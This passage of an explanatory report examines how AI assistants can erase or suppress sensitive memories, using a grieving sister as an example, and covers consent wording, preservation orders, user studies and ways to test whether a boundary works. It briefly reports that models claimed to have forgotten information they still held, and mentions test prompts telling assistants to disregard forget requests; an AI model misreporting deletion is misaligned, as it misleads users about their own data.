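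OpenAI challenged the order, and the parties resolved the dispute over future deletions by agreement. Judge Wang approved the agreement on 9 October 2025, which ended OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs as of 26 September. The agreement didn't require OpenAI to delete everything it had already saved. MLex reported that the company would keep the older data, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and would continue to preserve outputs from certain accounts.

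In an update on 22 October, OpenAI said it still held limited user data from April to September 2025. Only a small legal and security team could access the data, and OpenAI said it would not hand it to the newspaper or the court "at this time". It also said it had resumed its usual practice of deleting chats within 30 days unless it had a legal or security reason to keep them.

Because the order focused on outputs, the wording an assistant uses to confirm a boundary matters. Suppose a user had written "Never mention my miscarriage" in June 2025, and ChatGPT had replied, "I won't bring up your miscarriage again." OpenAI might have had to preserve that reply, as an output, even if she deleted the chat immediately. A reply of "Understood" would not have revealed the topic. OpenAI's account of the order mentions chats and developer content but not saved memories, so it is unclear whether the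 order would also have covered a boundary stored as a memory.

A preservation order can interfere with both full erasure and retained suppression, but the risk lasts longer with suppression. Once a provider has finished deleting a topic, a later order can't recover it. A suppression record has to exist for as long as the boundary does, so an order could require the provider to preserve it at any point, and the user might then be unable to have it deleted. A consent notice should therefore say that a legal order can delay deletion. Users who are mainly worried about a court case have a good reason to choose full erasure before an order is made.

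## Explaining the choice to users

People who ask an assistant to forget something may want different things. Ohrimenko gives four reasons for wanting a message deleted. Users may have shared something sensitive or something that is no longer true. They may not want the assistant to use a detail in later conversations, or they may worry that an assistant with access to outside tools will reveal it. Deletion helps someone who wants nothing on record. Someone whose circumstances have changed needs a correction, and someone like Tom's sister may need a suppression record.

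### What people want an assistant to forget

In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected 179 incidents from 146 people in the United States who had told an AI assistant something and later wished it would forget. They asked participants to describe the information without repeating it, and sorted the answers into fifteen categories.

Some of these categories are familiar from privacy law: identifying details, health, finances, the body and sexuality, ethnic and cultural background, and ideological beliefs. Others cover legal and administrative proceedings, sensitive career matters, romantic relationships, family and other close relations, conflicts with friends or colleagues, and stigmatised activities such as drug use. The rest are emotionally vulnerable disclosures, negative views of oneself, and adverse life events. Bereavement is an adverse life event, so this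 list explicitly covers Tom's death, whereas Anthropic's list of sensitive topics doesn't mention bereavement.

The first 96 participants gave examples of all fifteen categories, and another 50 added no new categories. Because Xu and colleagues recruited only people who had wanted an AI to forget something, the survey shows what kinds of information people want forgotten but not how common each kind is. A category can also contain both welcome and unwelcome memories. Someone may be happy for an assistant to remember that they work in technology, but not that they are looking for another job.

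The participants' accounts pointed to four needs. They wanted to see whether something had entered memory, since some found out only afterwards. They wanted easier controls, because they struggled to find the right conversation or the delete button. They wanted assurance that deletion had worked, since some had deleted things repeatedly without feeling sure. They also needed a safe place to share sensitive details, because they couldn't get advice about their health, relationships or legal problems without sharing them. Tom's sister, for example, had to share his diagnosis to ask what it meant.

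### Keeping information out of memory

Xu and colleagues designed a system called FENCE to meet these needs. Users choose which of the fifteen categories to protect, and all fifteen are selected at the start. A language model checks each message, and if it finds a protected category, FENCE keeps the whole conversation out of memory. The assistant can still use the information within that conversation.

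A protected conversation starts in a "vanishing" state. FENCE deletes it after 24 hours, or after three days or a week if the user prefers. Users can instead keep the conversation in their history but out of memory, or treat it as a normal chat. A banner above the message box shows which categories FENCE detected and what will happen to the conversation.

FENCE applies a category rule to what the assistant stores. It would have kept new conversations about Tom out of memory, but it doesn't remove older memories or stop the assistant from finding his birthday in a connected calendar. It can also mislabel messages. In a test on 1,300 messages, the model used in FENCE found 82% of the category labels that a majority of three researchers had assigned, and 68% of its labels were correct. The researchers agreed least often about adverse life events, the category that includes bereavement.

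Xu and colleagues then asked 15 people to complete the same task with FENCE and with an ordinary memory system, in varying order. Both versions let them inspect and delete memories afterwards. Each participant received an invented scenario based on something they had once wanted an AI to forget. They sent a prepared message, then took whatever steps they thought would keep the information out of memory.

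| Measure | Scale | Ordinary memory, median | FENCE, median | Participants who rated FENCE better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usability | 1–7 | 5.75 | 6.25 | 10 of 15 |
| Trust in how the system manages memory | 1–5 | 3 | 4 | 10 of 15 |
| Understanding of what the system remembers | 1–5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 12 of 15 |
| Mental effort (lower is better) | 1–9 | 4 | 3 | 7 of 15 |

The differences in usability, trust and understanding were statistically significant, but the difference in mental effort was not. With ordinary memory, only three participants found the page for managing it. Seven instead asked the assistant in the chat to forget, delete or stop retaining the information, and two deleted the conversation.

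These are first impressions from one-hour sessions with a small group. FENCE also began with a screen explaining how memory would work, which may account for some of the improvement in understanding. The trust ratings measure how much participants believed the system, not how well it protected them. Some participants disliked losing a whole conversation from memory because of one sensitive remark, especially when the chat had months of other useful material. One pointed out that a novelist might want the assistant to remember a character's traumatic past.

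### When an accurate memory is unwelcome

Keeping a topic out of memory is one way to avoid unwanted reminders. *Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026) examines how an assistant should use the memories it does have. The researchers interviewed 14 users of AI companions, which are chatbots used for company or role-play, and based their findings on eight interviews about memory.

One participant described a companion that kept returning to details of a painful experience despite attempts to move on. Another had deliberately started a new conversation and didn't want an earlier personal problem to come up in it. A third was happily singing karaoke when the companion asked, "are you okay?", because the participant had been in a low mood two days earlier. Guo and colleagues suggest that closing a subject, changing it or starting afresh can indicate what a user wants left alone. An assistant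 that waits for a formal instruction would miss these signals.

Participants also complained when companions failed to use information they had deliberately provided. One wanted the companion to ask before using a memory, while others wanted to inspect, correct or delete what it had stored. Guo and colleagues see no conflict between these wishes, because permission to keep information is separate from permission to use or mention it.

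Guo and colleagues turned these findings into Reconsider, a set of instructions for choosing whether a model should ignore a memory, use it silently, mention it, or ask first. Under these instructions, a request not to mention something also rules out hints and metaphors. In 400 comparisons based on invented scenarios, two language models used as judges rated Reconsider above a short set of basic instructions by net margins of 15 and 23 percentage points. The judges often disagreed, and no users rated the replies. Guo and colleagues point out that the model still receives the unwanted memory, so Reconsider can't guarantee that the memory will stay out of the reply.

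### What people think deletion does

Users can choose sensibly between erasure and suppression only if they know roughly what each one does, and many don't. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 Chinese users, most of them students, for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*. Some thought an assistant remembered things only within one conversation. Others thought it added their chats to the model's training data. A third group thought it summarised conversations or picked out points to keep, which is closer to how saved memories work. Many admitted they didn't know.

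If Tom's sister thinks memory ends with each conversation, she may start a new chat and assume the assistant no longer remembers Tom. If she thinks the model has absorbed everything she wrote, she may see no point in deleting a saved memory.

Some users expect too much from deletion. Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025), in *Hoovered up as a data point*, surveyed 211 people in the UK who used AI assistants at least monthly. Many believed that a company could make a trained model unlearn their information, but no company has put a method for this into wide use. Other users expect very little. One interviewee in the study by Zhang, Ma and colleagues doubted that deleting a memory in the app removed it from the company's database. An AI companion user quoted in *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026) was sure that the provider kept a copy.

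An explanation has to list what remains as well as what the provider deletes. Listing only the deletions would mislead users who assume everything is erased and fail to convince those who doubt it. Even careful users may need both lists. One participant in the FENCE study deleted both the memory and the conversation to "cover my bases", and still didn't know whether the assistant could use the information.

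### Four users with different aims

Tom's sister wants to avoid reminders of him. She may not mind that the information exists, and she may later want to reread the chat where they planned their holiday.

A manager has pasted a colleague's confidential medical letter into a chat to get help with a reply. The colleague never agreed to share the letter with an AI company, so the manager wants no copy to remain. A suppression record that named the colleague's illness would repeat the disclosure the manager is trying to undo.

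A woman has asked an assistant about divorce, and her husband sometimes uses her laptop. *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (Xu et al., 2026), a study of shared AI accounts, found that people delete sensitive questions, use temporary chats or avoid private subjects because others may read their history. She has reason to delete the chats, and a saved list of topics the assistant must not mention would be as revealing as the chats.

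A man who used to be vegetarian now eats meat, but the assistant keeps suggesting lentils. He has nothing to hide and doesn't want to avoid the subject of food.

| User's aim | Option that suits it | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid reminders of a brother who has died | Retained suppression | Other people may find the record, and some mentions may get through |
| Remove a colleague's confidential letter | Full erasure | Summaries of the letter may survive, and the manager may enter the information again |
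| Hide questions about divorce from a partner | Full erasure, including the request | A solicitor's email could bring the subject up while the partner is reading |
| Replace an outdated food preference | Correct the memory | An old chat may bring the former preference back |

For the woman considering divorce, a reminder could be as harmful as a visible record. If the assistant can read her mailbox, she should disconnect the mailbox or use an account her husband can't open. Product design also affects how easily she can judge her situation. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) notes that in September 2026, ChatGPT began showing a memory summary by default instead of individual memory entries. Her husband might see less at a glance, but she would also find it harder to check what was stored.

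The former vegetarian needs the assistant to store "eats meat" and treat the older information as out of date. Neither of the main options does this. If he erased the old preference, the assistant would have to guess what he eats, and if he suppressed the topic, it might stop offering recipes unless he asked.

### What to tell users before they choose

Before Tom's sister decides, the provider should tell her what it will remove and from where, what will stay, how Tom could come up again, who could see a record of her request, and whether she can reverse her choice. The table gives sample wording for each point. The erasure wording is for a case where the provider can find every derived copy and she has agreed to delete his birthday from her calendar. The suppression wording is for a case where the provider keeps her existing chats and memories.

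| What she needs to know | Wording for full erasure | Wording for retained suppression |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider removes | "We'll delete Tom from your chats, memories, summary and connected calendar, including this request." | "We won't delete anything." |
| What stays | "Backup copies may last up to 30 days, or longer if a court orders us to keep them." | "Your chats and memories about Tom will stay. We'll also keep a note of this request." |
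| How Tom could come up again | "The assistant may mention Tom if he comes up in a new message or a connected app, or by chance." | "The assistant will try not to raise Tom, but it may sometimes slip. You can still ask about him." |
| Who can see a record | "Once the backups are gone, we'll have no record that you asked." | "Anyone who can open your settings can read the note. Some of our staff may also have access." |
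| Whether she can reverse it | "You can't undo this." | "You can remove the note later, or choose to delete everything." |

The promise in the first erasure sentence is the hardest to keep. If the provider can't trace every summary and reply that mentions Tom, it should promise to delete "what we can find" and explain which stores it searches. The provider also needs to warn her that erasing the birthday will delete it from her own calendar, including on her phone. If she keeps the calendar entry, the provider must leave the calendar out of the promise, and the erasure won't be full.

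The sentence about backups is accurate only if 30 days is the provider's real limit and also covers logs. The sentence about having no record would be false if the provider kept a history of memory changes. The warning about new messages, connected apps and chance remains true even after complete erasure. "You can't undo this" is true of the deleted chats, although she could tell the assistant about Tom again.

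In the explanation of suppression, "We won't delete anything" is blunt, but it corrects the likely misunderstanding that suppression deletes memories. "Will try not to raise Tom" is more accurate than "will never mention Tom", because both models and filters make mistakes. If the assistant may still use its memories of Tom without mentioning him, to avoid an upsetting suggestion, the provider should add, "What we know about Tom may still affect its answers."

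The sentence about who can read the note would be incomplete for a work account, where an administrator may also have access. The offer to delete everything later is accurate only if the provider has an erasure option, and a court order could delay the deletion. If the provider plans to keep a note but remove the existing chats and memories, the suppression wording in the first two rows would have to change.

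### The word "forget"

A button labelled "Forget Tom" would be misleading if it only stopped the assistant from mentioning him, because most users would reasonably expect it to delete something. "Stop bringing this up" describes suppression better, and "Delete what's stored" describes erasure. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" correctly refers to replies rather than storage, but it implies that references will stop, whereas OpenAI says the button reduces them.

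*Always-On Agents* found that researchers also use the word loosely, often for methods that delete nothing. In *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, Ramesh (2026) points out that an assistant can stop repeating a fact that is still in its memory. He built a system that excludes a deleted exchange from the stored data a model can draw on. The model revealed fewer deleted answers than when he only told it to forget, but a test could still distinguish the edited memory from one that had never contained the exchange.

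Users will keep typing "forget", whatever the buttons are called. *Privacy Control in Conversational LLM Platforms* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined six assistants and found that commands in ordinary language gave users flexible but often ambiguous control. If a user writes "forget Tom", the assistant could ask, "Do you want me to stop bringing this up, or delete what's stored?" This clarifies the request without repeating Tom's name.

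### Confirmations that repeat the topic

A confirmation can itself be an unwanted reminder, as in "I won't mention Tom's death again." The same fault appeared in one of Guo and colleagues' scenarios, where a user wanted to celebrate finishing an exam. The model without Reconsider suggested setting aside "the exam, the sleeplessness" and worries about failing. Both judges objected that it had brought the worries back by saying they could be put aside.

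Automatic notices can do this too. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) reproduces a notice that ChatGPT showed in January 2026 after saving a memory, along with the saved text. If the system stored a boundary in the same way, the notice could show Tom's sister the instruction she had just given, and she might see it again whenever she reread the chat.

A neutral confirmation such as "Done. I'll leave that alone" avoids naming the topic, but it doesn't show whether the assistant understood the user. It might have blocked a colleague called Tom when she meant someone else. The best time to check is before confirming, while her message is still on the screen. The assistant could ask, "Do you mean one person, or anything related to them?" Later notices could then refer to "a topic setting", with a button to show the details.

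The sample wording should follow the same rule. It uses Tom's name here for clarity, but a real product could use "this topic" throughout. FENCE's banner would need a similar change for someone who is grieving, because a label such as "adverse life events" above the message box is itself a reminder.

### Which option should come first

If Tom's sister doesn't answer straight away, the provider has to decide what to do in the meantime. The main argument for suppressing first is that she can still choose erasure later, but she can't recover erased chats. Someone who can't bear reminders now may be glad in two years to still have the plans for a last holiday together.

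Several participants in the FENCE study were willing to accept too much protection because they could always add missing information to memory later. That works for facts, since Tom's sister could tell the assistant again that he lived in Leeds, but she couldn't recreate an old conversation.

The argument for erasing first is that a partner, a thief or a court could get hold of whatever the provider keeps while the user is still deciding. For a woman considering divorce, one more day of storage could be worse than losing every chat.

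A single default would fail some users badly, so the wording of a request is a better guide. A user who says "never bring this up" is asking for suppression, and one who says "delete this" is asking for erasure. "Forget this" could mean either, so the assistant should ask. Until the user answers, it can avoid the topic in the current conversation without creating a lasting record. Even when a user clearly asks for suppression, the provider may need explicit consent before it stores a record of a health topic to avoid.

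FENCE's countdown suggests a compromise in which the assistant stops using the information immediately and deletes it later. However, FENCE starts the countdown automatically. If all fifteen categories are selected, it could delete a conversation about Tom's diagnosis the next day because his sister hadn't noticed the banner. A provider using this approach should start the countdown only after the user chooses deletion. It should also offer a "delete now" button, because a partner could notice a conversation that stays in the history for 24 hours marked with a countdown.

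### Mixed options

A provider could erase the information about Tom and keep only a category, such as "bereavement". It might tell the user, "We'll delete what's stored about this person and keep a note to avoid raising bereavement. The note won't include a name. It may miss some mentions and affect other conversations about death." The sentence about the name is accurate, but some participants in the FENCE study worried that choosing categories could itself reveal something sensitive. Four of the fifteen protected every category, which wouldn't single out any one subject. A user who suppressed every category would lose much more, because the assistant would avoid raising almost anything personal.

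Some boundaries could expire. One participant in the study by Zhang, Ma and colleagues wanted timed deletion, and a participant in Guo and colleagues' interviews said of a temporary mood that "one week is enough". Expiry works well for a surprise party or a bad week. The setting could say, "The assistant will try to avoid this topic until 1 July. We'll then delete the note, and the topic may come up again." For Tom's sister, this would cover his birthday this June but not next June, when the calendar entry repeats. A reminder that a boundary is about to end should not name the topic.

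An app could also keep the list on the user's phone, instead of with the provider, and check each reply there before displaying it. The app might say, "This list stays on your phone. Anyone who can unlock the phone may be able to read it. It won't work on your other devices." The first sentence is accurate only if the phone does the checking and excludes the list from online backups. If the app sends the list to the model with every message, the provider receives it each time and may store it in the chat. The model that FENCE used to classify messages can run locally, so checking on the user's device may be practical, although a phone would probably need a smaller model. This option suits someone who distrusts the provider more than the people around her, but it would be a poor choice for the woman whose husband reads her laptop.

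### Whether people would use the choice

One objection is that most people will ignore another setting, and several studies support this. Malki and colleagues found that only 7% of the people they surveyed had opted out of model training. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, a survey of 300 ChatGPT users in the United States by Tran, Lu and colleagues, found a wide gap between users' privacy concerns and their behaviour. One person Zhang and colleagues interviewed had turned memory on and never opened the page for managing it.

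The objection is right about settings that users have to find for themselves, but it is weaker when the choice appears in reply to a request the user has just made. In the FENCE study, more than twice as many participants typed a request in the chat as found the memory page. People also use simple controls that address a problem they already have. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) studied people who use chatbots for emotional support and reported that 46% of those shown a "Delete Conversation" control had used it before. One participant wanted an option to delete particular topics.

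Each extra option still takes effort to understand, and FENCE didn't clearly reduce the effort of managing memory. The assistant should therefore ask one question with two answers, and put expiry dates, categories and lists on the phone behind a "More options" link. This would help people who ask an assistant to drop a subject, but not people who change the subject without giving an explicit instruction. For them, the assistant has to notice that they have moved on, or be cautious by default about what it brings up.

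## Checking a boundary without seeing the topic again

Suppose Tom's sister chose suppression in March, and the assistant hasn't mentioned him since. She can't tell whether the boundary is working or nothing has happened to bring him up. Asking "Do you still remember Tom?" would mean typing his name and reading the reply. It would also create a new chat about him, and the system may save a memory from it.

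She wouldn't learn much from the answer either. Ohrimenko found that models failed to delete information even when they claimed to have forgotten it. An honest "yes" wouldn't show that the boundary had failed, because a rule against unprompted mentions still lets the assistant answer questions about Tom.

### Three claims to check

When a provider tells a user that the setting is working, the provider could mean that the content is gone, that the rule exists, or that the system applies the rule. The user can inspect different things depending on whether she chose full erasure or retained suppression.

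| Claim | After full erasure | Under retained suppression |
|---|---|---|
| The content is gone | She can look for gaps in the chats, memories and calendar, but can't see backups or logs | The provider may not claim this, because it can keep the chats and memories |
| The rule exists | There should be no rule, and finding one would mean the erasure was incomplete | She can open the suppression record |
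| The system applies the rule | There is no rule to apply, so she can only notice whether Tom comes up | She can watch the replies, and the provider can log what it blocks |

With full erasure, she would have to search for Tom's name just to check that it is gone from the stores she can open. An empty result would cover only those stores. Earlier tests also showed that an assistant can fail to answer questions about a secret while its memory still holds enough information to infer it.

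Suppression at least leaves a record the user can check. But an entry in the settings doesn't show that any other part of the system reads it, and a display such as ChatGPT's Sources panel may omit some of what influenced a reply.

### When a hidden person comes back

Social media users faced this difficulty before AI assistants had memories. For *Am I Never Going to Be Free of All This Crap?*, Pinter, Jiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed 19 Facebook users in the United States who had come across upsetting content about a former partner. Ten had encountered painful memories in On This Day, a feature that showed users their old posts and photos. One man going through a divorce saw a message in which his wife had called him the best husband ever.

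Another man had scrolled back through his timeline and deleted, one by one, all the reminders he could find of a past relationship. On This Day still showed him others that were in his profile but not on his timeline.

Blocking people also left gaps. One woman blocked her ex-husband, his family and their mutual friends, but Facebook then suggested that she befriend relatives of the woman his girlfriend was married to at the time. Pinter and colleagues call these surrounding connections the "social periphery". In The Conversation, Pinter described an old photo of a beach holiday that upset someone even though the ex-partner wasn't in it. A check that only looked for a name would miss both that photo and a suggestion that Tom's sister revisit a cycling route they had planned together.

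Some participants blamed themselves. One woman who considered herself good with technology saw the reminders as her own failure. Pinter and colleagues suggest that people who lose confidence this way may not try better settings later, which is a reason to give users some evidence that a control works. Participants in the FENCE study also wanted such evidence.

On This Day let users block particular people. One participant learned this only during his interview, and then hesitated to block his ex-wife because it felt like erasing 13 years of his life. If a settings page listed hidden people by name, he would face that decision again whenever he opened it, even to change something else.

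### Controls that do less than they seem to

Users often judge a control by whether things seem better afterwards. A 2022 experiment by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, shows why this is unreliable. According to Mozilla's *Does this button work?*, 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension that could add a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. Mozilla randomly assigned them to groups, which determined what signal the button sent to YouTube. In the control group, it sent none.

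Mozilla then counted "bad recommendations", meaning videos too similar to one the person had rejected. Compared with the control group, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of them, removing the video from the watch history prevented 29%, "Dislike" 12%, and "Not interested" 11%.

The control group is the most useful part of Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* for Tom's sister. The study paired each rejected video with every video YouTube recommended afterwards. In the control group, only about 2.3% of these pairs were bad recommendations, so a button that did nothing could easily have seemed to work. Bad recommendations also became rarer over time, whether or not YouTube had received feedback. An assistant might likewise mention Tom less as the chats about him get older, and his sister could wrongly credit the boundary.

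Two other studies used simulated users, which are accounts controlled by software, and found much larger effects for "Not interested".

| Test | Platform | Who rejected the videos | Reduction from "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla, 2022 | YouTube | Volunteers using YouTube normally | 11% of bad recommendations |
| Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* | YouTube homepage | Simulated users rejecting one of four political or religious topics | 88% of videos on the topic |
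| Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You* | TikTok feed | Simulated users rejecting cooking videos | 84% of videos on the topic |

The figures don't contradict each other, because the studies measured different things. The simulated users repeatedly rejected a single topic, while Mozilla's volunteers could reject anything and may have kept watching similar videos. The 88% also applies only to YouTube's homepage, because Liu and colleagues found that no control significantly changed the recommendations beside a playing video. Those recommendations can draw on what the user is watching. An assistant may have a similar weakness when a conversation is already close to the unwanted topic.

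Good results on TikTok didn't always last. Kaplan and colleagues ran 15 tests across cooking, fitness and sports betting, in which some accounts rejected a topic for 200 videos and then started watching it again. In five of the tests, the topic returned at a significantly higher rate than on a matching account that kept rejecting it. When the accounts had skipped the videos instead of pressing the button, this happened in 11 of the 15 tests. A boundary could weaken in the same way after Tom's sister asks for help with the letter about his flat, so a check made before that request wouldn't be enough.

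The simulated users also watched each unwanted video before marking it "Not interested". A person using TikTok's control this way would have to sit through the topic to reject it. In Liu and colleagues' survey of 300 American YouTube users, 44% didn't know the "Not interested" button existed. Those who knew about it thought it worked less well than "Don't recommend channel", although "Not interested" had performed best in the simulated tests.

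People may also feel reassured by a setting that does nothing. Vaccaro and colleagues found that a fake control over a Twitter feed raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) tested this again in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, with 762 people who browsed a feed for a minute. Some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, and others had an identical slider that only shuffled them. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was about 0.13 points.

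The newer result suggests that fake settings don't usually please people much. Using the fake slider raised the estimated chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%. Hsu and colleagues found no clear sign that the real slider did more, so we still can't judge whether a setting works by how satisfied people are with it.

None of these experiments involved an AI assistant, so their percentages don't measure how well "Don't mention this again" works. But they show that testing such a button requires comparing the results with what would have happened without it.

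### What a long silence shows

Tom's sister can still learn something by counting. Suppose the assistant would mention Tom in a proportion p of relevant conversations, meaning those in which he might plausibly come up. If the conversations are independent, the chance of no mention in n of them is (1 − p)^n. When she has seen no mentions, the highest rate she can't rule out at 95% confidence is the one that would make this chance 5%:

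p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 60 conversations, this gives about 4.9%. Dividing 3 by the number of conversations gives a quick approximation. If the assistant mentioned Tom in one out of 20 relevant conversations on average, she would still have roughly a 5% chance of not seeing his name in any of the 60.

| Relevant conversations with no mention | Highest rate still compatible, at 95% confidence | Time needed at one a week |
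|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 10 weeks |
| 60 | 4.9% | 14 months |
| 100 | 3.0% | about 2 years |
| 300 | 1.0% | nearly 6 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 58 years |

A single mention raises these figures. If the topic comes up in one of 60 conversations, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 7.7%, and she would need about 470 conversations in total, with no further mentions, to bring that upper limit down to 1%.

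Conversations about soup recipes don't count towards the total, because her brother Tom was never likely to come up in them. To count properly, she would have to decide after each conversation whether he could have come up, which would keep him on her mind. The calculation also assumes that the assistant never changes. If the company replaces the model after eight months, her earlier conversations are weak evidence about the new one.

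She can get some evidence sooner by testing the same control on a harmless subject. For example, she could tell the assistant that she collects teapots, check that it mentions them when she asks for present ideas, then set a boundary on teapots and ask again in several new chats. If the teapots keep appearing, the control is faulty. If they stop, it can work for at least a simple topic, though Tom is a harder case because he appears in more places and has a common name.

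### What the settings page can show

A neutral label lets her confirm that a boundary exists without reading what it covers. If she names the boundary "blue folder" when she sets it, the settings page would show "Blue folder: on". This proves only that an entry with that name is active. The underlying text might still refer to the wrong Tom, or the system might not apply it. The label also shows that she is avoiding something, so a partner who sees it may ask what it means. She may come to associate the phrase with her brother too, so she should be able to change it.

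The page could also describe how the rule works without identifying the topic. A description such as "One person; unprompted mentions only; includes calendar and email" would help her notice if a connected app was missing. The page should leave out the date she created the boundary because it could be close to the date of his death.

A covered entry hides its full wording until she asks to see it. She can then check that it applies to her brother and not a colleague, although she has to see his name to do so. The cover has to work everywhere. It fails if typing "to" into the settings search box brings up "Tom", or if a screen reader announces the hidden text.

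A count of how often the rule has acted, such as "Acted 14 times since March", shows that the filter has at least been running. But the count includes harmless replies that the filter blocked by mistake, which made up about half the total in the earlier example, and it leaves out every mention that got through. A count of zero could mean that Tom never came up or that the filter was off.

The number can also be a reminder. If it jumps from 2 to 9 in the week of Tom's birthday, his sister will know why. Someone else with access to the account might work out from the dates that something happens every June.

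A better display would be "Last tested: this month". The provider could regularly run the filter on a made-up name that has nothing to do with her, and update the display when the filter catches it. This would show that the filter is switched on, but not how well it recognises Tom. The provider could keep the detailed log outside the model's context and use it to investigate faults.

### Asking someone else to look

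Tom's sister could ask a friend to open the covered entry, check the calendar, and ask the assistant about plans for June. The friend might report that the wording was right but the birthday still appeared once. Tom's sister would then know what to fix without reading the replies herself.

The friend can confirm what the visible stores contain and how the assistant behaves in a few test conversations. But if the friend asks ten questions and sees no mention of Tom, that rules out only a mention rate above 26%. The test chats also add new mentions of Tom to the account, so the friend should use a mode that doesn't save chats, or delete the chats afterward and check that no new memories remain.

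The larger drawback is that the friend would see the account. Tom's sister may not want anyone to read the chat about his diagnosis. A provider could offer a helper view that shows only the boundary and its test results. Even this wouldn't suit someone hiding questions about divorce if the person they would naturally ask for help is close to both partners.

Involving other people can also cause friction. One woman in Pinter and colleagues' study had to ask her relatives to stop liking her ex-husband's pictures. Another upset her family by removing her name from their photos. Some users will prefer a test they don't have to explain to anyone.

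### Automated tests on a copy of the account

A provider could test the account much more thoroughly by making two temporary copies of it, one with the rule and one without. Software would send both copies the same questions, such as "What's on in June?" or "Can you write a birthday card for my brother?" Another program would read the replies and report only the totals.

Kaplan and colleagues' TikTok study used a similar design. They recorded which videos an account had watched or skipped, and sent the same history to TikTok from new accounts. They first checked the method on four copies, which received about as many cooking videos as the original and far more than accounts with no history. They could then give each copy different instructions, knowing that all of them had started with the same history.

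Watching or skipping a video affects what TikTok shows next, so measuring the feed through normal use would have changed it. Kaplan and colleagues avoided this for their check by requesting the next 200 videos without reporting any viewing. Asking the assistant about Tom can likewise add new memories of him. Asking on a temporary copy of the account leaves the real one unchanged, provided that the copy can't write to it or to her calendar. Each question should also start from a fresh copy, so that one test can't influence the next.

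Suppose the copy without the rule mentions Tom in 12 of 60 conversations and the copy with the rule never does. If the rule made no difference, the chance that all 12 mentions would come from the copy without it is about 1 in 7,500, so the rule almost certainly has an effect. If neither copy mentions him, the test can't show whether the rule works, because there were no mentions for the rule to prevent. Crediting the rule in that case would be a mistake, one that BEMULA's paired dialogues also guard against.

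The test questions have to match the boundary. Xie and colleagues included attack questions that told the assistant to disregard earlier requests to forget. These help show whether information remains, but a correct answer wouldn't breach a rule against unprompted mentions. Tom's sister mainly needs to test with ordinary requests that don't name him.

The program that reads the replies can also miss mentions. In the TikTok study, the language model that sorted the videos found about 79% of those that people had identified as cooking. If a checker found only 79% of the mentions of Tom, a clean result in 60 conversations would be compatible with a true rate of about 6.2% instead of 4.9%. Provider staff could measure this error on invented accounts, where reading the replies wouldn't intrude on anyone.

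His sister might see the result "300 tests completed; no mentions found". This would be evidence that the system applied the rule to those kinds of question that day, with an upper limit of about 1% on the rate of mentions if the checker missed none. She wouldn't have to see the questions. However, the provider would briefly hold two more copies of everything in her account, and would have to delete them and their logs afterwards. It should get her agreement first.

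Testing an erasure this way is more awkward because the natural comparison is with the account before the deletion, and keeping that version would mean keeping the information about Tom. The provider could run the comparison just before it finishes the erasure, then delete both copies. Otherwise, it could test the deletion method on invented accounts.

### An outside audit

All these tests depend on the provider reporting the results honestly. An independent auditor can test the same controls on test accounts, so the audit doesn't have to reveal anything about Tom. His sister would see a published report with the number of tests, the share of mentions that got through, and how often the control blocked harmless replies.

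Recent audits of child safety features show that outsiders can find features that fail. In 2026, the Cybersafety Research Center at New York University tested features advertised by Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Its researchers asked whether each feature worked as described and whether a child could realistically use it, according to their summary of the report, *Broken, Buried, or Missing*, on the Social Science Research Council's website. They judged 51 of the 86 features to be broken, buried in the settings or missing. After a teenager's test account searched for eating disorder content, TikTok suggested searching for "how to pretend to eat your food".

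Egypt Independent reports that the researchers used accounts with children's birthdates, and adult accounts to test whether adults could get around the restrictions. They labelled nine features "missing" because they couldn't trigger them. A similar audit of assistants would need accounts with several years of invented chats, a calendar and a mailbox, since an assistant can easily keep a boundary in an empty account.

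Companies may dispute the results. In 2025, child safety groups judged only eight of 47 Instagram safety features to be completely effective, according to the South China Morning Post's *Many of Instagram’s teen-safety tools ‘simply are not working’, study finds*. Instagram's owner, Meta, called the study misleading. An auditor can make such disputes easier to settle by publishing the test questions and the rules for counting a failure.

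An auditor who sees only replies can't establish that content is gone. For that, the provider would have to give the auditor access to its storage, backups and deletion procedures. Even then, the finding depends on which memories the auditor compares. When Ramesh deleted an exchange from an experimental memory, the edited memory closely matched an independent recalculation on the remaining entries, so the deletion had worked as designed. But as mentioned earlier, the edited memory differed from one that had never contained the exchange, and an auditor who made only the first comparison would have missed this.

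An audit of invented accounts also doesn't cover Tom's sister's account. Her boundary might have failed because of a fault the auditor never encountered, or because the company changed the system a week after the report.

### Receipts and hashes

A signed receipt is a statement with the provider's digital signature. Anyone can use the provider's published key to confirm that the statement came from the provider and that nobody has altered it. After an erasure, Tom's sister might get a receipt listing the stores the provider searched, the date, and when the last backup would expire. She could keep the receipt herself, and because the signature would prove where it came from, the provider wouldn't have to keep a record of her request.

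The receipt would prove what the provider said, but not that it was true. A company that deleted one of its two copies of the chats could issue exactly the same receipt as a company that deleted its only copy, and nobody could tell the difference by examining the receipt. Making a copy leaves no mark on the original, so no test of the original can rule out another copy elsewhere.

A signed statement could still be valuable in a dispute, because it is hard to explain away if it turns out to be false. Hsu and colleagues mention a Facebook setting that appeared to limit sharing to friends, while Facebook still shared data with apps those friends used. A lawsuit and a $5 billion settlement followed.

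Under suppression, a receipt could contain a hash of the boundary's wording. When the user later opened the covered entry, their device could recompute the hash. A match would show that the wording hadn't changed, so the system hadn't, for instance, merged "my brother Tom" into a general rule about family. It wouldn't show that the system had applied the boundary.

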